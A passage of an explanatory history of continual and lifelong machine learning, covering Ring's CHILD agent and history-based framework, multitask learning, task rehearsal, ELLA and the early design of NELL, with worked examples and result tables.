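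### How CHILD works

Ring built an agent to fit this description and called it CHILD, for Continual, Hierarchical, Incremental Learning and Development. CHILD uses Q-learning to estimate the future reward of each action. It stores the estimates in a neural network that Ring designed, called Temporal Transition Hierarchies, instead of in a table.

The network begins with sensory units and action units. Each sensory unit stands for one thing the agent can sense, and has the value 1 when the agent senses it and 0 otherwise. Each action unit stands for one move, and its output is the estimated value of that move. A weighted connection runs from every sensory unit to every action unit, and the action unit adds up what arrives:

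aᵢ(t) = Σⱼ ŵᵢⱼ(t) · sⱼ(t)

In Ring's mazes exactly one sensory unit is on at a time, so the sum has only one nonzero term. At this stage the network is equivalent to a Q-learning table, with one weight for each sensation-action pair. This is enough as long as the correct response to each sensation is always the same.

The symbol ŵ is the weight the network actually uses at time t, and it can differ from the stored weight w. CHILD can attach a higher-level unit, l, to a single connection, and the unit then adjusts that connection:

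ŵ(t) = w + l(t − 1)

The value of l(t − 1) depends on what the agent sensed one step earlier, so the same sensation can lead to different moves in different contexts.

Ring's mazes 1 and 2 show why the agent needs to use what it sensed earlier. The mazes are grids, and the agent's only input on each square is a number that encodes which neighbouring squares are blocked, so many squares have the same number. In maze 1 the agent can make the same move whenever it senses a 9. In maze 2 some squares marked 9 require a different move, and the agent has to tell them apart by what it sensed just before.

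Some made-up values show the effect on a weight. Suppose moving east from a 9 is worth 0.9 if the agent has just left a square of type A, but only 0.3 after a square of type B, and each update moves the weight halfway to the latest value. If A and B alternate, a weight that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.7, falls back to 0.5, and keeps switching between the two, and no single value is right for both cases.

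CHILD detects this with two running averages for each connection. One is the average change, in which increases and decreases cancel out. The other is the average size of the change, regardless of direction. CHILD builds a higher-level unit for the connection when

average size of change > Θ × |average change| + ε

With Θ = 0.56 and ε = 0.11, if every update raises the weight by 0.2, both averages are 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.56 × 0.2 + 0.11 = 0.222. The average size is below this, so CHILD doesn't build a unit, and the weight keeps moving toward a better value. If the changes alternate between +0.2 and −0.2, as in the example, the average change is close to zero and the right-hand side falls to about 0.11. The average size is still 0.2, so CHILD builds a unit.

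(The constants also set limits on the test. Alternating changes smaller than 0.11 never produce a unit, so the agent tolerates small conflicts. A perfectly steady change of more than 0.25 per update would produce one that it doesn't need, because above 0.25 the left-hand side is larger even without any conflict.)

The new unit receives connections from all the sensory units. Their weights start at zero, so adding the unit does not change the agent's behavior at first. The unit then learns from the corrections to the connection it adjusts. When Q-learning raises the weight of the connection from 9 to "east", the network uses that correction as the unit's error and raises the weight of the connection to the unit from whatever the agent sensed one step earlier. In the example, the stored weight could end up at 0.6, with l at +0.3 after A and −0.3 after B. The weight in use would then be 0.9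 after A and 0.3 after B, which is correct in both cases.

If the previous square is ambiguous too, the higher-level unit's own weights start to swing back and forth. CHILD then applies the same test to them and gives the unstable weight a unit that takes its input from two steps back. The hierarchy can keep growing this way, and each level adds one step of memory where the agent needs it. Ring regards Temporal Transition Hierarchies as the first method of its kind to lengthen its memory gradually in order to resolve contradictions.

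### Longer memories

Ring had tested the network on its own before he used it in an agent, training it to predict the next item in a sequence, with no actions or rewards. In *Learning Sequential Tasks by Incrementally Adding Higher Orders*, Ring compared it with recurrent networks, the usual choice for such problems. A recurrent network feeds some of its output back in as input at the next step, so traces of earlier items can persist. Training it can require working out how a current error depends on activity many steps earlier. In Ring's network, a higher-level unit can never affect its own input, so there are no feedback loops and training is much simpler.

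One test used the Reber grammar, a small diagram of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. A random walk along the arrows produces a string of letters, and the network has to predict which letters can come next, which it can't do from the current letter alone. Ring's network learned the task after an average of 206 strings, while published results for recurrent networks ranged from about 19,000 to 25,000.

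The other test, devised by Michael Mozer, measured memory directly. The network received two sequences in alternation, one beginning with X and the other with Y. Both continued with the same letters until the opening letter appeared again, and the network had to predict that letter. The figures for the two rival networks are Mozer's.

| Length of gap | Standard recurrent network | Mozer's network | Ring's network | Units Ring's network built |
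| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 468 training sets | 328 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 | 9,830 | 992 | 8 | 19 |
| 10 | more than 10,000 | 1,630 | 12 | 27 |
| 24 | no result | no result | 26 | 49 |

In these results, Ring's network needed one more pass through the training data for each step added to the gap. That is a very large advantage, but Ring called the tests "tiny" and said he had customised the network's parameters for them. He also pointed out that a network that has learned to bridge a ten-step gap has learned nothing about an eleven-step gap.

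Another of his caveats is more serious for an agent meant to learn forever. If events are partly random, the weights keep swinging however much context the network takes into account, so it keeps adding units. The strings of the Reber grammar are generated randomly, and Ring had to impose a limit of 40 units to stop the network from adding more to predict the random choices. A real environment is always noisy, and the test for adding units can't distinguish noise from a context the agent hasn't found yet.

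### Nine mazes

The main experiment used a series of nine mazes, which grew from 12 states to 60. Ring designed each maze to be similar to the one before and a little harder. The agent's input did not identify which maze it was in.

The agent first made 100 training runs through a maze, choosing its moves partly at random. It then made 100 test runs, in which it always took the move with the highest estimated value. If it reached the goal every time, it went on to the next maze; otherwise, it trained for another 100 runs. Ring ran 100 agents that kept their networks from one maze to the next and compared them with 100 that started each maze with a new network.

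The agents that kept their networks did much better on the hard mazes. Their training on all nine mazes totaled about a third of what an agent needed to learn maze 9 alone from scratch, so an agent that had to learn only maze 9 would have saved time by learning the eight easier ones first. The agents that started from scratch also had an advantage, because Ring tuned the parameters to each maze for them but not for the continual learners. Two of the 100 continual learners failed, compared with five of the 100 others, but this difference is too small to mean much.

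He then returned the continual learners to maze 1. On average they needed about 20% of their original training steps to relearn it, and about two-thirds of them needed no retraining. If those agents count as zero in the average, the remaining third needed around 60% of the original training, so some had forgotten a good deal. The agents also performed about 20% worse in testing than when they first learned the maze. Since every agent had to reach the goal on all 100 test runs to pass, this presumably means they took longer routes.

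This was much milder than the collapse in McCloskey and Cohen's arithmetic network, but the comparison isn't quite fair. A maze agent can choose correctly with inaccurate estimates as long as the best move still has the highest one. The later mazes also resembled maze 1, so some of the training on them probably served as practice for it.

### Was it the hierarchy?

In the maze experiments, Ring compared CHILD only with itself. The comparisons show that CHILD benefits from earlier mazes, but they can't show that the benefit depends on hierarchical learning, as his definition would suggest. Testing that required running a different learner through the same series of mazes.

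Andrew Cahill's master's thesis at the University of Otago, *Catastrophic Forgetting in Reinforcement-Learning Environments* (2010), rebuilt Ring's nine mazes and CHILD, using Ring's parameters, and added two simpler agents. One used a Q-learning table in which each entry depended on the current square and the three squares before it. The other used a standard neural network trained by backpropagation, with the same four squares as input.

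When the agents started from scratch on each maze, CHILD learned faster than the table. The standard network kept up with the other two for the first five mazes but took around 100 times longer than they did on the last one. When the agents kept what they had learned, the table's results were, in Cahill's words, "essentially identical to CHILD". The standard network also improved greatly, and was only four or five times worse than the other two.

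A table has no hierarchy and doesn't build skills out of simpler ones, but it keeps its old entries, and many of them are still correct in the next maze because Ring designed the mazes to overlap. The standard network gained more from the series than either of the others, even though Cahill had shown in other experiments that it forgets badly when it learns mazes in sequence. Cahill attributes the improvement to shaping, which means training a learner on a graded series of tasks. Animal trainers use shaping to teach a pigeon to press a button. They reward it first for entering the right half of the cage, then for standing near the button, and finally only for moving its beak close to the button.

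I can't answer this objection for the nine-maze result, so I attribute the speed-up largely to the order of the mazes.

The table had an advantage over CHILD because Cahill specified in advance that three earlier squares would be enough. CHILD had to learn how far back to look, and in which situations. This difference matters more as the task requires a longer memory. With 16 possible inputs per square, the current square and three earlier ones give 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations, and each extra step of memory multiplies that number by 16, whereas CHILD adds units only where it finds a conflict. A hierarchy might therefore win clearly in a series of mazes that required long memories, as it did on Mozer's gaps, but nobody has reported that experiment for these agents.

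Cahill also found CHILD hard to implement and to use reliably, and he could find no other working version described in the literature. For practical use he preferred a standard network with pseudorehearsal. To preserve old responses, this method mixes new training data with made-up inputs labelled with the network's own earlier outputs. His best version took about three times as long as CHILD on the continual series.

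Even apart from the question of hierarchy, nine mazes are a small test of continual learning, which Ring defined as open-ended. The largest maze had 60 squares, the agent had only four moves, and there was no noise. Ring also chose the order of the mazes. An agent with no final task would meet problems in whatever order they came, and might face something like maze 9 first. Running the same mazes in random order would have shown how much CHILD depended on the order Ring chose.

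### Learning without separate tasks

The nine mazes are separate tasks with clear boundaries, even though CHILD receives no signal when one ends. Ring removed task boundaries from the theory in *Toward a Formal Framework for Continual Learning*, a short paper for a 2005 workshop on inductive transfer (transfer between tasks).

He starts with a definition of when transfer is possible. Suppose that a task's function f can be broken down into simpler functions F = {f₁, …, fₖ} and a rule C that combines their outputs:

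f(x) = C(f₁(x), …, fₖ(x))

A set F of simpler functions is a minimal basis for a task if together they produce an accurate enough result and none is superfluous. Two tasks allow transfer if they have minimal bases that share at least one function. For example, "is this a red square?" breaks down into "is it red?" and "is it square?", while "is this a red circle?" breaks down into "is it red?" and "is it a circle?". Both tasks use "is it red?", so a learner that has mastered one already has part of the other.

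Ring's intuition, which he doesn't prove, is that transfer helps more when the shared functions make up a larger fraction of all the functions involved, here one out of three, and when the combining rules are simple. He also notes that the definition is weak if the combining rule can be arbitrarily complex, because the simpler functions could then just pass on the raw input. Every pair of tasks would share those functions, and the combining rule would do all the computation.

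Reinforcement learning poses a further difficulty because the connections between states may change, perhaps predictably, as well as the rewards. If only the rewards change, an agent with a separate model of its actions can recalculate the values, but changes in the connections are harder to capture.

Ring traced the difficulty to the standard mathematical description of the environment, the Markov decision process. It assumes a set of states that can recur indefinitely, with fixed probabilities for what follows each action. He replaced the states with the agent's history. Each moment m = (o, r, a) consists of an observation, a reward and an action, and the history up to time t is

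h(t) = (m₀, m₁, …, mₜ)

For every history h and every policy π, meaning a way of choosing actions, there is a probability distribution over possible futures. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward from now on, given everything that has happened so far. When time moves in separate steps, this is

π*ₜ = argmax E[Σ γ^(τ−t) · r(τ) | h(t), π]

where argmax picks out the best policy, the sum runs over future times τ, and γ again reduces the value of delayed rewards. The subscript t matters, because the best policy may be different at every moment.

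If the goal in a maze moves one square clockwise each time the agent reaches it, a Q-learning table indexed by the agent's position becomes partly wrong after every success. Yet the same rule connects the agent's history to its future throughout. A Markov decision process can also describe this maze if each state includes the goal's position, but somebody has to know in advance what to include. Treating the entire history as the state would avoid this problem, but then no state would ever recur, and Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof for Q-learning requires the agent to try every action in every state repeatedly. Ring presents his framework as a superset of the classical one, in which the environment may be a Markov decision process but doesn't have to be.

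The agent runs three processes all the time. It fits a model to its history, uses the model to predict the reward from different policies, and changes its policy to increase the predicted reward. Because the model keeps changing, the agent's short-term objectives can change at any moment, and it no longer makes much sense to ask which task it is on. Ring proposed thinking of this as continual transfer. At each time step the agent transfers from everything it has seen so far to a problem that may be new. If Fᵗ is the set of simpler functions in its model at time t, the condition for transfer is

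Fᵗ ∩ Fᵗ⁺¹ ≠ ∅

so that successive models have at least one function in common. In simple cases the agent keeps all its old functions and adds new ones, much as CHILD keeps its units and builds more. CHILD's network also fits the framework in another respect, since it estimates the value of the next action from recent history.

The framework assumes that the world has enough structure for each model to be useful in building the next. The paper contains no experiment or specific algorithm, so it offers a way to state the problem but no evidence that an agent can solve it. Later researchers took up its central step. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Ring's dissertation with first posing the problem and retains the generality of his environments. Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that the Markov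 decision process works against the goals of continual learning. *Position* (2026) likewise adopts a formalism based on histories.

Ring's equations let the agent learn from its entire past, which grows with every step. Thrun had called it impractical to keep the data from many earlier tasks, and an agent that never stops would run into the same problem. With finite memory, it would have to choose which parts of its history to discard, and the framework has no rule for choosing.

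## From the 1995 workshop to lifelong machine learning, 1995–2018

Thrun, Mitchell and Ring were all on the programme of "Learning to Learn: Knowledge Consolidation and Transfer in Inductive Systems", a workshop held in Vail, Colorado, on 1 and 2 December 1995, after that year's Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). Rich Caruana organised it with Mitchell, Thrun, Jonathan Baxter, Lorien Pratt and Daniel Silver, and announced it in *NIPS 95 Workshop on Transfer* (Caruana, 1995).

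The organisers thought that learning from a blank slate was limited, and they wanted to find the principles behind the various ways of using earlier knowledge. They asked what makes two tasks "related" and how to predict whether transfer will help or hurt. The talks covered both transfer and forgetting, which researchers still discussed together in 1995. Ring spoke about continual learning, Thrun about identifying relevant tasks, and Anthony Robins about rehearsal, which reduces catastrophic forgetting by retraining a network on old examples along with new ones.

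In 1997 Pratt and Thrun edited an issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, which they said would not have been possible without the workshop. Its four papers were one by Baxter, one by Caruana, Ring's article on CHILD, and one by Jürgen Schmidhuber and two colleagues on agents whose policies can modify themselves. In their *Guest Editors' Introduction*, Pratt and Thrun (1997) called the subject "inductive transfer" and never used the term "lifelong learning". They also edited a book, *Learning to Learn* (1998), which included Thrun's chapter "Lifelong Learning Algorithms", on his object recognition methods. The same research therefore had at least three names within three years of the workshop.

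### Learning several tasks at once

Caruana's multitask learning trains one network on all the tasks together, with an output for each, instead of learning them in sequence. Caruana published on it in 1993, the same year as Thrun and Mitchell's first lifelong learning paper, so neither programme is simply an offshoot of the other.

Silver and Mercer (2009), in *Life-long Learning Through Task Rehearsal and Selective Knowledge Transfer*, give a small example with two tasks. One is to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on, and the other is to give the opposite answer. A network with a single output can't learn both because the labels contradict each other, but a network with two outputs can, and both outputs can use the same hidden units.

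Baxter supplied the theory. He proved that the number of examples needed for each task falls as the network learns more related tasks together, and that the shared representation makes later tasks from the same domain easier to learn. Counting weights gives the intuition. A network with 11 inputs, 6 hidden units and one output has 72 weights leading into the hidden layer and 7 leading out of it, or 79 in all. If eight tasks share the hidden layer, there are 72/8 + 7 = 16 weights per task. (This isn't Baxter's proof, and weights aren't examples, but fewer weights usually need less data.)

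The theorem assumes that the tasks are suitably related, and the workshop's participants had hoped to define what that means. It also doesn't guarantee a benefit in any particular case, as the multitask network's weak result in Thrun's shoe experiment shows.

Multitask learning needs all the data at once, which is the bigger problem for a lifelong learner. To add a ninth task, the learner has to go back to the examples of the first eight.

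### Task rehearsal

Silver worked on this problem with Robert Mercer at the University of Western Ontario. They described their solution in *The Task Rehearsal Method of Life-Long Learning* (2002) and gave a fuller account in 2009. Their method extends Robins's pseudorehearsal, which Cahill later preferred to CHILD, to a sequence of separate tasks.

One of Silver and Mercer's test problems was to predict coronary artery disease from a patient's age, sex, blood pressure, chest pain and electrocardiogram. Suppose the system has learned to do this for patients in Cleveland and in Budapest, and has stored a small network for each. It then receives a few records from a hospital in Long Beach and feeds each one into both stored networks, which might output 0.8 and 0.3. If the Long Beach patient had the disease, the record becomes a training example with three targets: 1 for the new task, and 0.8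 and 0.3 for the old ones. They call this a virtual example.

A new multitask network then learns all three tasks from random starting weights. If there are too few real records to rehearse the old tasks, the system adds inputs whose Long Beach diagnosis is unknown and leaves them out when it calculates the error on the new task. If the finished network is accurate enough on test data, the system stores it for use in later tasks.

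Unrelated old tasks can do harm, so Silver and Mercer gave each one a relatedness score Rₖ between 0 and 1. In effect, the network minimises

E = E₀ + Σ Rₖ Eₖ

where E₀ is the error on the new task and Eₖ the error on old task k. If every Rₖ is 1, this is ordinary multitask learning, and if every Rₖ is 0, the network learns the new task alone. The score combines the correlation between the two tasks' labels with a measure of how far they use the same hidden units.

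They tested this on four groups of tasks, with 20 repetitions each. One group had eight artificial tasks with 11 inputs. Each task followed a rule about four of the inputs, such as "A or B is above 0.5, and C or D is above 0.5". The later tasks had far fewer training examples than the first. On the last two tasks, the network with relatedness scores made significantly fewer errors than a network that learned each task alone. On an earlier task with 40 examples, however, learning alone worked well, and rehearsing all the old tasks with equal weight made the results significantly worse. The scores removed much, but not all, of this harm.

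Silver and Mercer had deliberately made most of the artificial tasks unrelated. In the heart disease group and another on forest cover, where the tasks had more in common, the scores improved accuracy only marginally over equal weights. The experiments therefore support rehearsal when data are scarce, but the evidence for selecting among old tasks comes mainly from problems designed to require selection.

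The method also saved space. The eight artificial tasks together had 325 training examples of 12 numbers each, or 3,900 numbers, while the eight stored networks had 79 weights each, or 632 in total. By this count, a network takes less space than the data once a task has seven examples.

Forgetting can't occur in the stored networks, because nothing changes them. But their number grows with every task, and the system has to rehearse them all unless it leaves out the less related ones. Silver next aimed to consolidate the tasks in one large network. *The Consolidation of Task Knowledge for Lifelong Machine Learning* (Silver, 2013) reviews this work. By 2004 he and Ryan Poirier had found that rehearsal could add tasks to such a network without loss, and could even improve the old ones. This required many examples, many hidden units, a low learning rate and some protection against overfitting.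 In 2011 a different design, in which all the tasks shared every weight, retained old tasks only some of the time. Silver concluded that this system had not resolved the stability–plasticity problem.

### Did interest lapse?

Zhiyuan Chen and Bing Liu wrote the first textbook on the subject, *Lifelong Machine Learning*, published in 2016 and revised in 2018. In the 2018 edition, they write that research in the area "has not been extensive" in more than 20 years. The dates in their short history of the field support this. Of the works they list, five appeared from 1995 to 1998, two from 1999 to 2009, and more than 20 from 2010 onwards.

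The gap exists partly because their history leaves out at least five papers that Silver and his colleagues published between 2003 and 2008, and Ring's 2005 paper on continual transfer. Several of these used other terms for the subject. Silver's group presented one at a meta-learning workshop in 2005, and its 2008 article in *Machine Learning* had "inductive transfer" in its title. In 2003 James Carroll and colleagues took a method that Thrun and Joseph O'Sullivan had developed for grouping related tasks and extended it to reinforcement learning. A survey of meta-learning came out in 2002, and three surveys of transfer learning appeared between 2008 and 2010, which suggests that researchers had not abandoned the subject.

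Interest in transfer grew, but few researchers worked on learners that retain what they learn over a long series of tasks. Chen and Liu suggest some reasons. Transfer learning and multitask learning usually need only a few similar datasets and no permanent store of knowledge. A lifelong learner needs many tasks and several components that work together, and researchers then preferred single algorithms with a clear statistical basis. Much of the available data was also unsuitable, since learning to assess loan applications helps little with predicting illness.

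They also argue, less convincingly, that methods such as deep learning can't easily use prior knowledge. Silver, Yang and Li (2013), in *Lifelong Machine Learning Systems*, regarded deep networks as relevant to lifelong learning because they develop features that many tasks can share.

### ELLA

In 2013 Paul Ruvolo and Eric Eaton of Bryn Mawr College published the Efficient Lifelong Learning Algorithm (ELLA) at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They started from GO-MTL, a recent multitask method by Abhishek Kumar and Hal Daumé III. In the paper, they remark that one could also call lifelong learning "online MTL", meaning multitask learning in which the tasks arrive one at a time.

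Each task t has a model with d parameters, which form a vector θₜ. ELLA builds all these vectors from a shared library L, a matrix with k columns:

θₜ = L sₜ

The vector sₜ gives the amount of each column that task t uses. Most of its entries should be zero, so that each column represents a reusable piece of knowledge and tasks with nothing in common can use different columns. The aim is to find the library that minimises

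(1/T) Σₜ min over sₜ of [ (1/nₜ) Σᵢ loss(f(xᵢ; L sₜ), yᵢ) + μ‖sₜ‖₁ ] + λ‖L‖²

ELLA averages the prediction error over the T tasks so far, using the library in the way that best suits each task. Here nₜ is the number of examples for task t. The μ term sums the absolute values of the entries in sₜ, which discourages using many columns for a task, and the λ term keeps the numbers in L small.

Minimising this directly would mean going through all the old data and recalculating every sₜ whenever a task arrived. Ruvolo and Eaton made two changes. First, ELLA learns the new task on its own to get θₜ, and replaces the task's data with an approximation of how the error grows as the parameters move away from θₜ:

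(θₜ − L sₜ)ᵀ Dₜ (θₜ − L sₜ)

The matrix Dₜ measures how sensitive the error is to each parameter. Second, ELLA calculates sₜ only when data for task t arrive, so it can update L from running totals whose size doesn't depend on the number of tasks.

In an invented example, the tasks are to predict exam scores at two schools from earlier marks and attendance. The library has one column, every Dₜ treats the two parameters equally, and the penalties are negligible. Suppose the correct parameters are (3, 3) for both schools, but each school has so little data that learning its task separately gives poor estimates.

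1. The first school's data give θ₁ = (4, 2). ELLA sets L = (4, 2) and s₁ = 1.
2. The second school's data give θ₂ = (2, 4). The closest multiple of L is 0.8 × (4, 2), so s₂ = 0.8.
3. ELLA updates the library to fit both schools: L = (1 × θ₁ + 0.8 × θ₂) / (1² + 0.8²), or about (3.4, 3.2).

The second school's model is now 0.8 × L, or about (2.7, 2.5), which is much closer to (3, 3) than the school's own estimate was. The first school's model has also improved, from (4, 2) to (3.4, 3.2), without any new data from that school. Ruvolo and Eaton call this reverse transfer. If the two schools really differed, the same update would make their models too similar, and the library would need a second column.

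They compared ELLA with GO-MTL, which trains on all the tasks in one batch, and with learning each task separately, using ten random splits of the data and 100 random task orders. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of GO-MTL's, and speed at learning all the tasks as a multiple of GO-MTL's.

| Problem | Tasks | ELLA, accuracy | Separate, accuracy | ELLA, speed | Separate, speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
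| Land mines in radar images | 29 | 99.7% | 98.0% | 1,350× | 3,342× |
| Facial movements | 21 | 99.4% | 97.3% | 1,828× | 8,511× |
| Artificial regression | 100 | 97.7% | 92.9% | 5,026× | 156,489× |
| London exam scores | 139 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 2,721× | 36,000× |

On the land mine data, GO-MTL took 231 seconds, so the speedup in the table implies that ELLA took about 0.17 seconds. Ruvolo and Eaton also report that ELLA learned each new task 38,400 to 502,600 times faster than GO-MTL. Those figures assume that GO-MTL starts from scratch for every new task, so they are roughly the speedups in the table multiplied by the number of tasks.

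The result is strong evidence that sequential learning can nearly match batch learning, but weaker evidence for transfer. On the three real problems, learning each task separately already reached 97% to 98% of the batch method's accuracy. For land mines, ELLA scored about 0.778 and separate learning about 0.764, where guessing scores 0.5. Separate learning was also necessarily faster, because ELLA uses it as a first step.

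Reverse transfer occurred in all four problems and helped the earliest tasks most. Later learning rarely made earlier models worse. In this respect ELLA did better than the networks that forgot the sums they had learned, but under easier conditions. Its models were linear or logistic, all the tasks in a problem used the same input features, and ELLA was always given the identity of the current task.

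Ruvolo and Eaton also proved that the library stabilizes, with changes that shrink in proportion to 1/T. They assumed that all the tasks come from one fixed distribution. If a new kind of task appeared after a thousand others, ELLA would give it about a thousandth of the weight in the library. This weighting is reasonable when the world stays the same, but a drawback for the kind of agent Ring had in mind.

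### A call for systems

Eaton also chaired an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) symposium on lifelong machine learning at Stanford University in March 2013. Silver, Qiang Yang and Lianghao Li argued there that researchers should move beyond learning algorithms to whole systems that learn, retain and use knowledge over a lifetime. Such a system needs to retain what it has learned and select what to transfer, and its designers have to consider how the two interact. Silver and colleagues cited NELL as an early example. They also listed names already used for such research, including constructive induction, incremental learning, continual learning and sequential task learning.

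They considered two objections. One was that machine learning should stick to the fundamental principles of learning and leave systems to engineers. They replied that the need to retain and transfer knowledge limits which algorithms and representations are suitable, so principles and systems can't be separated so neatly. The other was that testing a system on sequences of tasks increases the experimental work by an order of magnitude. They accepted this, and hoped that shared tools would reduce the work.

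By their standards, storing a new task should not make old ones less accurate, and using old knowledge should not make a new task take longer to learn. Preferably, transfer should also never produce a worse model than the new data alone would. Task rehearsal does not meet this last standard, because unrelated tasks sometimes made its results worse. ELLA does not meet the standard for learning time, because it first learns each task separately and then does further work.

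### Chen and Liu's definition

Chen and Liu came to the subject from a start-up that analysed opinions in product reviews. After many projects, they noticed that each new type of product brought fewer new words and features. Labelling thousands of reviews for every product seemed wasteful when "good" and "bad" mean the same thing whatever the product.

They begin with Thrun's description of a learner that has performed N tasks and uses what it learned to help with task N + 1. They add an explicit knowledge base, where the learner stores what it keeps from earlier tasks. The learner updates this knowledge base after each new task. It might contain old data, finished models or patterns the learner found by comparing earlier results. The tasks can be of different types and come from different domains.

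The 2018 edition set out to extend the definition, and lists five characteristics:

- learning is a continuous process;
- knowledge accumulates in the knowledge base;
- the learner uses that knowledge to help it learn;
- it can discover new tasks for itself;
- it can go on learning while it applies what it has learned.

Chen and Liu illustrate the last two with a robot that greets hotel guests. The robot should notice when it sees someone it doesn't recognise, ask for the person's name, take pictures and learn the new face, without an engineer giving it a dataset.

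Task rehearsal and ELLA have the first three characteristics but lack the last two, because people choose their tasks and supply the labels. Chen and Liu say a learner should "ideally" discover tasks and learn on the job, and admit that their definition is neither formal nor specific. They also describe a general architecture for a lifelong learning system, but say that no existing system has all its parts. The longer list is therefore more useful as a research agenda than as a test of which programs count as lifelong learners.

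The knowledge base also creates problems. A stored fact may be correct but not apply to the new task. For example, "quiet" is praise for a car but a complaint about earphones. A stored fact may also be wrong. Chen and Liu describe lifelong learning as a continuous form of bootstrapping, so it is open to the same build-up of errors. One defence is to keep only knowledge that has turned up in many earlier tasks. Another, which Mitchell's group used in NELL, is to check that different methods find the same fact in different contexts. According to Chen and Liu, both defences still let some errors through and also reject most of the correct knowledge.

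## NELL's design and its first 67 days, 2010

NELL, a lifelong learning system built by Mitchell's group, began running on 12 January 2010 (Mitchell, 2014, *Never Ending Language Learning*), three years before Silver and colleagues called for whole systems of this kind. Every day, the program had to extract more facts from the web and learn to extract them better than it had the day before.

Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe NELL's design and its first 67 days, up to about 20 March. Their test for the second job, improving, is whether the program can go back to yesterday's text and extract more information, more accurately. They expected this to be possible because information on the web is repeated. If one page states a fact in wording the program can't yet handle, another page probably states it in wording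 it can.

The project grew out of "Read the Web", a course Mitchell taught at Carnegie Mellon. Andrew Carlson, Justin Betteridge, Bryan Kisiel and Burr Settles worked on it there with him, and Estevam Hruschka joined them from the Federal University of São Carlos in Brazil. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), Google and the Brazilian research agency CNPq funded the work, and Yahoo provided the computing cluster and a fellowship for Carlson.

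In Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a feature from autumn 2010, Mitchell made the same complaint as Thrun about programs that learn from a single dataset. But while Thrun's object recogniser used finished tasks to help with a new one, NELL learned hundreds of functions side by side and kept retraining them, so each could help the others. (Carlson and colleagues count 531 functions, from three methods for each category and relation. Three times 178 is 534, so the count is slightly off.)

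The researchers gave NELL a list of 123 categories, such as cities, mammals and emotions, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays for which team. Each came with 10 to 15 seed examples. Each category also had five starter phrases, and each relation had five false examples, usually made by shuffling the true ones. The list recorded which categories contain others, which pairs exclude each other, and what kind of thing belongs on each side of a relation. NELL's text corpus held two billion sentences from 500 million English web pages that Jamie Callan's group had collected, and one component could also search the live web.

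NELL stored names without recording which ones referred to the same thing. "Carnegie Mellon" and "CMU" were separate entries, so the count of facts in its knowledge base included some facts more than once. "China" was a single entry for both the country and the tableware.

### Four ways to find a fact

Carlson and Betteridge wrote the Coupled Pattern Learner, which works on ordinary sentences. In "Daley is mayor of Chicago", the pattern "is mayor of X" picks out Chicago. The program finds patterns by bootstrapping from known members of a category and keeps the most specific patterns. It learned "cup of aromatic X" for beverages and "hearts full of X" for emotions. Patterns for relations have two gaps, as in "X ranks second in Y" for teams and leagues.

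The second component, Coupled SEAL, uses lists and tables on web pages. *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlson's doctoral thesis (2010), explains it with the example of US states. The program sends six known states to a search engine as one query, and the top result is a page listing members of the House of Representatives by state. In the page's code, the program finds the same characters before and after each of the six names. Anything else between those characters is probably a state too. On this page the method finds all 50 states, but also four territories: Guam, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Virgin Islands. If the knowledge base already lists Guam as something other than a state, the program can reject the page as too general. One such template that NELL learned for birds takes every entry in one web page's drop-down menu.

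Settles's Coupled Morphological Classifier classifies a name by its words, capital letters, beginning and ending, without using its context. It has one logistic regression model per category, which adds up the weights of the name's features and converts the total into a probability. In the university model, "college" has a weight of 2.076 as the last word, which multiplies the odds by about 8, and −1.381 as the first word, which cuts them to about a quarter. In the art movement model, the ending "ism" raises the odds. NELL uses the classifier to assess candidates that other components have found, and only for categories with at least 100 accepted members.

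Mitchell wrote the fourth component, the Rule Learner, which never looks at text. It searches the knowledge base for regularities and uses them to infer new relations. One of its rules was

athleteInLeague(X, Y) ⇐ athletePlaysForTeam(X, Z) and teamPlaysInLeague(Z, Y), probability 0.90

so that if an athlete plays for a team and the team plays in a league, the athlete is probably in that league. The Rule Learner ran once every ten iterations and produced 66.5 new rules each time, on average. A person checked them in a few minutes and approved 92%. One that failed gave a probability of 0.62 that a blog in the media business was a New York newspaper. Most of the approved rules added nothing, since only 12% of them implied a candidate that no other rule had implied.

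### Coupling

A bootstrap learner that starts from a dozen examples soon drifts from the category it is meant to learn. In Carlson's example, a learner given 15 seeds for the category of countries and no further guidance chose "war with X", "ambassador to X", "war in X", "occupation of X" and "invasion of X" as its best patterns. All five are reasonable phrases to find near a country's name, but they led the learner to add North Africa, Freetown and planet Earth as countries.

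The group's remedy was to learn many functions at once and rule out certain combinations of answers. They had introduced it for categories and relations in a workshop paper, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2009), in *Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations*. The fuller study, *Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning for Information Extraction*, appeared at the 2010 Web Search and Data Mining conference (WSDM), and Carlson's thesis includes its results. It used three kinds of coupling constraint:

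- Mutual exclusion, the remedy that Murphy and Curran had studied, keeps a name out of two incompatible categories, such as athletes and sports. Members of one category can therefore serve as negative examples for another.
- Type checking ties relations to categories. If playsSport(x, y) is true, x must be an athlete and y must be a sport.
- Agreement between views ties together two methods that examine different evidence about the same name, such as the sentences around it and the page code around it in lists. Both have to give the same answer.

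With mutual exclusion in place, the learner dropped patterns that often occurred with members of other categories. Its five best patterns for countries became phrases such as "nations like X" and "countries other than X".

To measure the effect, the group ran each method for ten rounds on 44 categories and 27 relations. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged up to 30 facts for each. The table gives the average precision across categories and across relations. The figures for uncoupled text patterns come from a talk by Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), *Never Ending Learning*, and the rest from Carlson's thesis.

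| Method | Categories | Relations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text patterns, uncoupled | 41% | 69% |
| Web lists, uncoupled | 59% | 91% |
| Web lists, coupled | 78% | 91% |
| Both methods, coupled and required to agree | 90% | 95% |

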